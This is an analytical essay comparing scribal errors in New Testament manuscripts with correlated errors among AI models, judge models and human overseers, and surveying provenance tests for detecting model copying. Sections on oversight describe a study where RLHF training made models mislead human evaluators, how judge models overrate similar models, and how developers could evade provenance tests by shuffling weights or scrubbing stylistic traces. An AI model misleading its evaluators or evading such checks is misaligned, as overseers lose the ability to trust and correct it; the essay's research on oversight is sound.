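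The New Testament text grew longer over time, which is puzzling if scribes mostly omitted words. Wilson attributes much of the growth to correctors, who restored missing words more often than they removed extra ones. In the chapters he studied, Codex Sinaiticus had 62 singular omissions and 36 singular additions. Correctors fixed 56 of the omissions and 28 of the additions, which left slightly more additions (eight) than omissions (six).

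### Did scribes make the text easier?

Wilson tested the harder-reading rule on 2,279 singular readings from eleven chapters. He classified each as nonsense, a change in sense, or a change in style that kept the sense. A reading counted as easier in style if its wording was smoother or more familiar. Only eight readings made the sense easier, while 244 made it harder without producing nonsense.

Wilson found the same pattern in earlier studies. Only five of Colwell's 1,014 singular readings and nine of Royse's 1,125 made better sense of the text. Even scribes with a reputation for rewriting seldom made the text clearer. In Mark 2, none of the combined 58 singular readings in Codex Bezae and Codex Washingtonianus makes the sense easier.

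This is a serious problem for the rule. The count reflects both how often the original text was difficult and how readily scribes changed it, so it bears on both ratios in the formula. If an editor knew only that one of two readings made easier sense and that the case was like those in Wilson's sample, the odds would be about 30 to 1 that the easier reading was original.

Editors usually know more than which reading is harder. Accidents often produce clumsy sentences but rarely produce a rare word that suits the author and the passage. Such a word has a higher prior probability of being original, and a scribe is less likely to have invented it. Wilson's method also treats every singular reading as an error, so if only one manuscript had preserved a difficult original, he would have counted it as a scribe making the text harder.

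Another objection to the sample is that editors don't need the harder-reading rule when one manuscript disagrees with all the others. They use it when each reading has wider support, and an easy error may be more likely than a hard one to gain that support. Maurice Robinson, who defends the Byzantine text, argues that difficult readings created by individual scribes seldom spread far.

Wilson therefore repeated the test on readings found in two or three manuscripts.

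| Effect on the text | In one manuscript (2,279 readings) | In two or three (750 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 24% | 7% |
| Harder sense | 11% | 9% |
| Harder style | 27% | 31% |
| No clear difference | 30% | 40% |
| Easier style | 8% | 13% |
| Easier sense | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Wilson concludes that the objection fails, and readings that make the sense easier are still very rare. But the shared readings show signs of the selection that his critics describe. Nonsense is much less common among them. Excluding nonsense, the share of readings with harder sense falls from 14% to 9%, and the share with easier style rises from 11% to 14%. Two or three manuscripts is also a low threshold, so the test can't show what happens to a reading that hundreds of scribes copied.

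The correctors' changes provide better support for the rule. Wilson counted 346 corrections to these singular readings. About 83% of the corrections removed nonsense or a reading that had made the text harder, though such readings were only 62% of all the singular readings. Correctors changed none of the eight readings that had made the sense easier. Most of the difficulties they removed were scribes' mistakes, so they were right to remove them. But someone who corrects whatever looks wrong will sometimes remove a difficulty that the author intended.

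Rabbeinu Tam and Erasmus had applied the argument to people of this kind, and it works better for them than for ordinary copyists. Farnes notes that Michael Holmes and others attribute most deliberate changes to readers rather than scribes. An editor can therefore trust the harder-reading rule more when the easier reading looks like a deliberate repair, as "in the prophets" does in Mark. The rule deserves little weight when the harder reading could have come from a missing word or a misread letter.

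This distinction is harder to apply when a mistake develops in two stages. A scribe may accidentally write nonsense, and a later scribe may change it into something that makes sense but is still odd. The odd reading then looks too meaningful to have started as an accident.

Singular readings are indirect evidence of a scribe's habits. Royse himself called for a study of copies whose source survives. Farnes studied several such New Testament manuscripts and describes the results in Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits*. Two ninth-century scribes copied the Greek and Latin text of Codex Claromontanus, though they knew little Greek. In the Greek passages Farnes tested, they added and omitted no words, but their mistakes often produced words that don't exist in Greek. In Latin, which they knew, they made many substitutions, mostly to match the standard Latin Bible, and produced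 very little nonsense.

The sixteenth-century scribe Camillus Venetus omitted seven words and added one in a sample of more than 4,000. Counting only his singular readings would have put his error rate at less than half its true level, because some of his mistakes also occur in other manuscripts. None of the scribes Farnes studied added more words than they omitted, but some added as many. Farnes concludes that editors shouldn't use length at all to choose between readings. The earliest known direct copy dates from the ninth century, so researchers still have to rely on less direct evidence for the scribes of the early papyri.

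## How often do AI models and overseers make the same mistakes?

AI researchers can ask hundreds of models thousands of questions with known answers and count the mistakes the models share. Philologists could seldom measure how often separate scribes made the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

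| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random figure | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer far more often than these averages. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

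They also tested which features of a model pair were associated with more agreement. On Helm, their figures imply about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to 74%, while sharing a developer adds only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same rise in accuracy adds five points, a shared developer adds seven and a shared base architecture adds eight.

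Mistakes in the answer key may partly explain why more accurate models seem to make more of the same errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions in a four-option test, and two models err independently. If each model is actually right 60% of the time, they will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 73%, because on most of those questions both models are right and the key is wrong.

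### A measure that allows for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes a measure of similarity called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability, over all the questions, that answers drawn from two models would match. If one model gives option A a 90% probability and option B 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their answers would match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%.

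Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if each were right on a random set of questions and spread its wrong answers evenly. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. Two models that are right 95% of the time would agree on 90.3% of questions by chance, mostly because both are right, so even if they agree on 91%, their similarity is only 0.07.

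Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

This doesn't rule difficulty out, because chance agreement is calculated as if every question were equally hard. Suppose two unrelated models each get every question right in the easy half of a test and 60% right in the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, but they agree on 70.7% of questions instead of the 65.3% expected by chance, which gives a similarity of 0.15. The similarity would be higher still if the hard questions also had one especially tempting wrong option. A positive score therefore doesn't explain why two models agree more than their accuracy predicts.

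The same paper examined nine judge models, which marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this was justified, since the more similar models were often more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

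A judge can overrate a related model without recognising its style. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, so a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had given the same one. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was mistaken.

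### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, because such averages depend on how they are calculated. For instance, if that figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random would score 67%.

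A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail on the same questions. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the panel includes much weaker models. The 15 models average about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. But a majority of 15 independent models with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors did make the vote much less accurate.

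At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers and voting fails to extract them.

All 15 models missed five of the questions, and each of the next five was answered correctly by only one model. Some of these ten were about a document the models hadn't received, and one depended on a court ruling from after their training. Others had "none of the above" or "both" as the right answer, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Unrelated models could easily all miss questions like these.

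### Estimates, forecasts and verdicts

Multiple-choice tests limit how a model can be wrong, but models also share errors when they can answer with any number. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly. All 15 tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. Even after the researchers removed this tendency, the errors of different models correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions flagged as possibly having a wrong answer changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

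Correlated errors are harder to interpret in forecasts, because a surprising outcome makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, each independently giving probabilities that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would correlate at 0.86. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about real events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77. That correlation alone doesn't establish Spiro's claim that the three function as one oracle with noise. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) has the same problem. It found that three models' errors about US stocks correlated at 0.96, but all three said "buy" at least 95% of the time, so a fall in a stock usually made them wrong together.

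Judge models share errors too, and the most accurate judges may share the most. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. The three judges were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Five smaller open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

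The researchers checked whether wrong labels could account for shared errors by randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels. The correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on the weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter. For judges that are right 92% of the time, wrong labels could account for a large part of the apparent errors.

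### Common descent or common difficulty?

Most of the studies above compare finished models on a fixed set of questions, so they can't separate inherited mistakes from mistakes that the questions make likely. Fortuna and Bertalanič state this limitation of their own correlations. An experiment can separate the two better by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

*Tempting wrong answers.* *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) varies the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views, while keeping each question and its correct answer the same. Models lean towards the popular options, much as scribes replaced rare words with familiar ones. Two unrelated models could therefore make the same mistake because one wrong answer is much better known than the others. However, the models probably learned which names are well known from similar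 text, so the shared mistake may come partly from their training as well as from the question.

People who never trained on the same text as the models also choose some of the same wrong options. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) used 502 reading questions. The models' answers identified the wrong option students chose most often on 54% of the questions, against 35% by chance. Not every test has wrong options that are especially attractive, and on the visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026), models spread their wrong answers about evenly among the options.

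*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares human and AI judgements of whether 999 images were real or synthetic. The four models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them. Correlations between people and models were only 0.26 to 0.34. If the models made the same mistakes only because some images are hard for everyone, people should have made those mistakes too. The models therefore share some weakness that people don't have, which could come from their training data or from how they process images.

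Hossain and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty. They measured how hard each item was for the smaller judges and adjusted for that when comparing six leading ones. The average correlation hardly changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. These small changes are weak evidence against difficulty as an explanation, because on the first dataset the smaller judges' errors correlated with those of the leading judges at only 0.07. An item that is hard for a weak judge isn't necessarily hard for a strong one, so the adjustment could hardly have made much difference.

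The spread of "vegetative electron microscopy" through several models is still one of the clearest cases of an error caused by shared training text, because researchers could trace the phrase to particular pages. Broader evidence is less direct. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), models from four developers gave 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems, and their patterns of over- and under-attributing features correlated at 0.937. The paper's explanation is that the models learned from the same text, but the developers don't disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check this.

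*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares general-purpose models with RoBERTa, an older model that researchers train on labelled examples of the task. The general-purpose models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa misclassified different ones. Shared training could explain this pattern, but so could RoBERTa's different architecture.

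Studies conflict on whether models that share a developer or base model are more likely to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt to check product labels, reports error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families on one dataset and lower ones on another, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that three Llama models from Meta often failed on different problems. Of the problems that at least one of them failed, all three failed 36% on a mathematics competition, but less than 1% on five-digit multiplication.

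Manrique and colleagues argue that ability matters more than developer, because the strongest models in their study formed one cluster and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped the models by all their answers, right and wrong. Accurate models would cluster even if they had nothing else in common, because they would agree wherever they were right. Philologists don't group manuscripts by shared correct readings for the same reason.

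Developers often train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", a process called distillation. *ErrOPD* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that students inherit errors, because its researchers planted the error themselves. They trained a teacher on lists in which the seventh item was sometimes a made-up product code, then trained students with two different objectives. One objective penalised students for leaving out things the teacher does, and those students put a nonexistent code in seventh place in 12.3% of samples. The other penalised students for doing things the teacher wouldn't, and those students never put one there.

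So a student can learn from a faulty teacher without inheriting a particular fault, and a fault it does inherit may look different from the teacher's. Most of the students' invented codes didn't begin with the same three characters as the planted one, so someone looking only for identical errors would have missed the connection. Using several teachers may not help much, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

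*Similar human feedback.* Developers also adjust models after their main training, using example answers and human preferences. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether this stage makes a model's answers more alike. They took a Llama model that had only had the main training and trained it on further examples, including one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model did not use the sandwich metaphor and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It learned the sandwich metaphor only after the researchers repeated it five to seven times in the training data. They conclude that the later stage mostly brings out and strengthens habits from the main training.

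Metaphors have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't directly explain shared errors. The evidence from judge models is mixed. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training in judging, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

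The format of a test can also make errors look related. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that tended to be missed together across 24 models. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. When Ali reordered the answers, the pattern stayed with the letters. Researchers who never reorder the options could mistake such a preference for shared ignorance.

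### Do human overseers share errors too?

People and AI systems make some of the same mistakes even when neither has seen the other's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including medical images, deepfakes and news headlines. Its figures imply that unaided people were right about 73% of the time when the AI was right, but about 57% when it was wrong. In the paper's proposed method, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement between the AI and the first person. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time.

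Showing people the AI's answer can add another shared source of error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If three inexperienced radiologists saw the same wrong suggestion and otherwise judged independently, a majority would be right only about 10% of the time.

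AI help can also reduce shared errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. The first divided 336 novices into four groups of 84. Each novice diagnosed 30 scans, and the AI was right on 25 of them. For every mistake, the researchers counted how many others in the group had missed the same scan. The fourth column below shows roughly what that number would have been if mistakes had been spread evenly across the scans.

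| AI help | Accuracy | Others who missed the same scan | If mistakes fell evenly | Accuracy that votes of three lost to shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 5.1 points |
| In training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 6.4 points |
| In diagnosis only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 2.3 points |
| In both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 2.0 points |

Without AI help, the novices tended to make mistakes on the same difficult scans. Help during diagnosis reduced this overlap, probably because the AI was right about many of those scans. The novices also disagreed with the AI about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong. Help only during training made individual novices more accurate, but slightly increased how much shared errors reduced the accuracy of a vote.

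The two experiments are compatible. An AI removes shared errors when it is right about cases people commonly miss and creates them when people believe its mistakes, so its overall effect depends on how often each happens. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas He and colleagues told the novices that the AI could be wrong.

AI suggestions can also influence the people who produce the labels used as correct answers in AI tests. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions. The suggestions shifted their labels towards the model's, and the model scored much better when the researchers graded it against those labels. An overseer using such labels would miss the errors that the annotators had accepted. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people with a favourable view of AI left more of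 its labelling errors uncorrected, so a group of such people might be especially likely to miss the same errors.

There is less evidence about whether one persuasive wrong answer misleads many people at once. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests models before and after training on human approval. After the training, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one set of questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. The answers had become more convincing without becoming much more correct. Once evaluators are wrong more than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. But these average error rates don't show how often different evaluators accepted the same wrong answer.

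It is also unclear how far AI errors have spread among people who choose for themselves when to consult a model. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for the general movement towards the truth, the study found no significant shift towards the models' forecasts. However, it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

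There is the least evidence on the effect of shared instructions. Human raters often follow the same guidelines, and an ambiguous or mistaken rule could lead all of them to the same wrong verdict. None of these studies gave groups of human raters different guidelines and compared the mistakes they shared, so the size of this effect is unknown.

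## Can shared errors show which AI systems depend on one another?

Counting the mistakes that two AI models share shows how often they fail together, but not whether one got its mistakes from the other. Database researchers met the same problem on the web, where sites often copy one another's listings without attribution. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) proposed a way to detect the copying in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Although they knew of no earlier work on the question, their central argument, like Maas's, is that independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely on the same mistake.

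### Copying between databases

In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source A is right about everyone. D and E copied from C and made some changes.

| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
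| D | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| E | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because C and its two copies outvote A and B.

The calculation resembles the one for two scribes, but it adds the probability that a copier took any given value from its source, because a website may copy some entries and collect others independently. The table below uses the settings that Dong and colleagues chose for real data. Each source is wrong 20% of the time, each fact has 100 equally likely false values, and a copier takes 80% of its values from its source.

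| For one fact, two sources give | Independent | One copies from the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.1601 | 400 |
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Different values | 0.3596 | 0.0719 | 0.2 |

Disagreement counts against copying without ruling it out. With these settings, one shared false value outweighs three disagreements but not four.

Using the table requires knowing which values are false, but working that out requires knowing who copied whom. Editors face the same circularity when they draw a stemma. To get around it, Dong and colleagues' program first estimates how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent, without assuming which values are true. It then counts votes, giving little weight to values that a source probably copied, and provisionally accepts the value with the most votes. It uses those answers to estimate the dependence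 again, and repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing.

In the first round, A and B share three values and look 87% likely to be dependent, while C, D and E look 99% likely to be. The three votes for Halevy being at UW therefore count as only 1.24 and the two votes for Google as 1.30, so the program accepts Google. By the second round, it has accepted as true every value that A and B share, so their probability of dependence drops to 18% and Google leads by 1.85 to 1.25.

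The program still gets Carey wrong, because UCI and AT&T have one vote each and BEA has 1.25. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives accurate sources more weight. A's estimated accuracy rises from round to round, and in the fourth round the program switches its answer to UCI. After eleven rounds, it puts the accuracy of the five sources at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%. The true figures are 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

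The program has to allow for copying from the start. If it used a simple majority vote in the first round, it would accept C's errors as true. C, D and E would then seem to share only true values, which is weak evidence of copying.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on author lists for computer science books from 877 online bookstores. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the right authors for 71% of them, weighting stores by accuracy alone for 79%, allowing for copying alone for 83%, and doing both for 87%. One version of the method identified 508 pairs of bookstores as probably dependent. The paper doesn't report checking whether those stores really copied, so the test shows that allowing for copying improved the answers but doesn't show whether the method found the right copiers.

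A companion paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009), explains how to tell which of two sources copied the other. Suppose 60% of the facts a site shares with another site are correct, compared with 90% of its other facts. The site probably copied the shared facts, since its other facts are much more accurate. The paper also warns that sources may agree on matters of opinion because they have similar tastes, as science fiction fans do about *Star Wars* films.

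### Copies of an accurate source

The method has little evidence to use when the copied source is nearly always right. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with sources that list US state capitals. Two poor sources share three wrong capitals, each of which multiplies the odds of copying by nearly 50. The estimated probability that the two are independent falls from 80% to 0.004%. Two other sources, each 99% accurate, share four correct capitals. This lowers the probability only from 80% to 79%, and the estimate would be the same if one had copied all four from the other.

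Shared right answers are some evidence of copying when both sources are usually wrong. The two poor sources, each right 20% of the time, both give Phoenix as the capital of Arizona, and this makes copying about five times as likely. But the calculation treats every fact as equally hard. If Phoenix is the best-known capital on the list, two poor sources could easily both get it right without copying.

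Dong and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this weakness. They simulated 25 ordinary sources and added a group of falsifiers who all gave the same false value for one fact. One falsifier answered the other facts independently, and the rest copied 80% of its answers and chose the remainder at random. If the copied falsifier was wrong about half of the other facts, it took around 500 falsifiers to get the false value accepted, because their many shared errors revealed the copying. If it was right about all the other facts, it took only four, because they shared a single error and their random answers looked like independent disagreement.

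AI judges could end up in this position by accident. Suppose a developer trains several judge models on the verdicts of one excellent model that misses a single kind of dangerous output. The judges would share almost no errors except missing that kind of output.

### When many models choose the same wrong answer

Whenever two sources agree, the equations of Dong and colleagues reduce to one formula for how much more likely they are to agree if one copied from the other than if they were independent.

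ratio = c/p + (1 − c)

Here c is the share of values a copier takes from its source, and p is the chance that an unrelated source would give the shared answer. The formula is the same for true and false answers, so its result depends on how rare the shared answer is.

AI test questions usually have few possible wrong answers. In the next table, the copying rate is always 80%, and the error rate is 20% in every row except the second.

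| Two sources share | Chance that an unrelated source gives it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 80% | 1.2 |
| A tempting wrong answer | 42% | 2.1 |
| The wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question | 20% | 4.2 |
| One of three equally likely wrong options | 6.7% | 12 |
| One of 100 equally likely wrong values | 0.2% | 400 |

The second row describes a question that 60% of models get wrong, with 70% of those choosing the same wrong option. If two models share that option, this is hardly better evidence that they depend on one another than if they share the right answer. This is polygenesis (the same error arising independently) on a scale that philologists seldom met, since every model that takes the test is presented with the same wrong option.

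On yes-or-no questions, a single disagreement between two judge models is enough to cancel the evidence from one shared wrong verdict. An overseer could therefore suspect a common source only if the models shared many wrong verdicts and rarely disagreed. If both models are very accurate, they may not make enough mistakes on the test to show this, and some of their apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key.

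An overseer needs an answer key to tell whether a rare answer shared by two models suggests that they depend on one another. The right answer to a hard question is also rare, and two strong models may each work it out independently.

Repeated estimation can't replace the answer key either. Dong and colleagues assume that an independent source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. This assumption can fail on a question with a tempting wrong option. If most models choose that option, the program would accept it as true, rate those models as more accurate, and treat their shared mistake as a shared right answer. The method therefore works best on questions that most independent models get right, which are not the ones where an overseer most needs help.

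### Finding indicative errors in a model

An indicative error, one that shows AI systems depend on one another, should be rare, arbitrary and specific. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" fits this description much better than a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, though even that phrase arose separately twice. A long written answer has more room for such errors than a verdict does.

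Multiple-choice questions can still be useful if someone selects them carefully. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, named their method after the philologists' family trees. It tests whether a suspect model derives from a known source model, and it keeps only questions that meet these conditions:

- The source model answers wrongly.
- It gives the same wrong answer when the options appear in a different order.
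- It prefers that answer to the next best by a wide margin, so that modest retraining is unlikely to change it.
- Unrelated models seldom give the same answer.

These resemble the philologists' conditions that an error should be unlikely to arise twice independently and hard to correct. Zhang and colleagues measured both, by running the source model on reordered questions and by testing unrelated models, whereas Maas complained in 1927 that nobody had such figures for scribes.

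In one demonstration, a model derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as Qwen-2.5-7B on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On 40 questions chosen by the method, the derived model matched it on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. The unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, also came from Alibaba, so the selected questions distinguished a derived model from one that merely had the same developer.

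Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. That is accurate enough to check a particular suspicion but less useful for searching through many models. If one pair in a hundred were related, an auditor who tested 10,000 pairs would find about 88 of the 100 related pairs and wrongly flag about 99 unrelated ones. The method also needs the source model's internal scores for each option, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspected model to evade the test.

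Shared stylistic habits, as well as shared factual errors, can suggest that one AI system depends on another. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual Unicode characters at a distinctive rate, and Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that this habit persists in models trained on their outputs. Similarly, a scribe's spelling tends to follow the main manuscript being copied. But a developer could easily replace the characters before training, so their absence would be very weak evidence that a model is independent.

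*Planted errors.* A developer can also plant an indicative error in a model in advance, for example by having the model memorise a random string of binary digits, known as a canary. An unrelated model would reproduce a particular string of 40 digits by luck about once in a trillion attempts, so there is practically no risk of polygenesis, and a match is strong evidence of descent. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, accept that canaries work but object that the developer has to alter the model. Canaries can reveal only the descendants of models that somebody marked beforehand. Failing to find a planted error is weak evidence of independence, because retraining may remove the error and a student model may not pick it up, as happened with some students in the experiment with made-up product codes.

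An overseer could also plant a different false but harmless detail in each judge model's case file. If the detail given only to judge A appears in judge B's report, B must have received A's file or something A wrote.

*Traces of training order.* Kuditipudi and colleagues found that training order leaves a mark on a language model without anyone planting it. Models predict text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier, and developers usually shuffle the text at random before training. The test checks whether a suspect model predicts later passages in the original model's training order better than earlier ones. A model independent of the original training run should show no such pattern, whatever text it learned from, because the order was random.

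The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it adds up over many passages. The researchers tested more than 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, a result this strong would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tests of independent models. The test also suggested that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

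This is the closest AI counterpart to Maas's physical evidence, such as the omission of exactly one line of the supposed source. The order of training passages, like the position of a line break, is unrelated to what the text says, so two models can't arrive at it by both being right or by both being prone to the same mistake. But the tester must know the order, and most developers don't publish it.

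### Models with several parents

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to reconstruct the family tree of language models. They borrowed a method from population genetics, treating prompts as genes and the models' continuations as genetic variants. Each model completed 128 unfinished lines from mathematical texts or computer programs, repeating each line 32 times. They then calculated how similar the models' continuations were and built a tree by repeatedly joining the closest models.

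The tree was correct for five models derived from Mistral 7B, whose makers had published their ancestry. This was a small test, since there are only 15 ways to connect five models in a tree of two-way branches. The program also put the root in the wrong place when it used computer code, much as the programs for manuscripts did.

On a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models, PhyloLM mostly grouped models into their known families. But it placed every model at the end of a branch, even a parent such as Mistral 7B that is still available alongside its descendants. It also mixed Falcon, OPT and Pythia models. Yax and colleagues attribute this to their training data, since each was trained on a version of Common Crawl. PhyloLM counts all similarities, so it can't separate those inherited from a parent model from those caused by training on the same text.

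Kuditipudi and colleagues describe two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. An earlier similarity test gave the pair a score of 0.80, while one of these models and a descendant made by training it further scored only 0.77. The test would have very confidently classified the separately trained models as related.

A tree also gives each model one parent, but many models have several. Maas saw no remedy for contamination, the mixing of sources in manuscripts, and AI developers mix sources far more thoroughly than scribes did. Developers merge the weights of different models, train a model on the output of several others, and adjust it with feedback that other developers may also use. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most provenance methods either test one pair at a time or pick the single most similar candidate. Such methods would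 assign a model with three sources only one parent, or none if no source contributed enough.

Some models combine parts from different sources, like a manuscript whose scribe switched to a different source copy partway through. A test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) can often locate the borrowed parts by examining the weights. The hidden units in a layer can appear in any order without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in separately trained models. A model derived from another usually keeps its parent's order. The test pairs the most similar units across two models and checks whether their positions match.

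Zhu and colleagues devised a test that identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. A developer could hide such a relationship by shuffling a model's units, so they also devised a test that works after shuffling and between different architectures. The second test showed which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and which layers Mistral-7B shares with StripedHyena-7B. Both tests need the weights, so an outside overseer can't use them on closed models.

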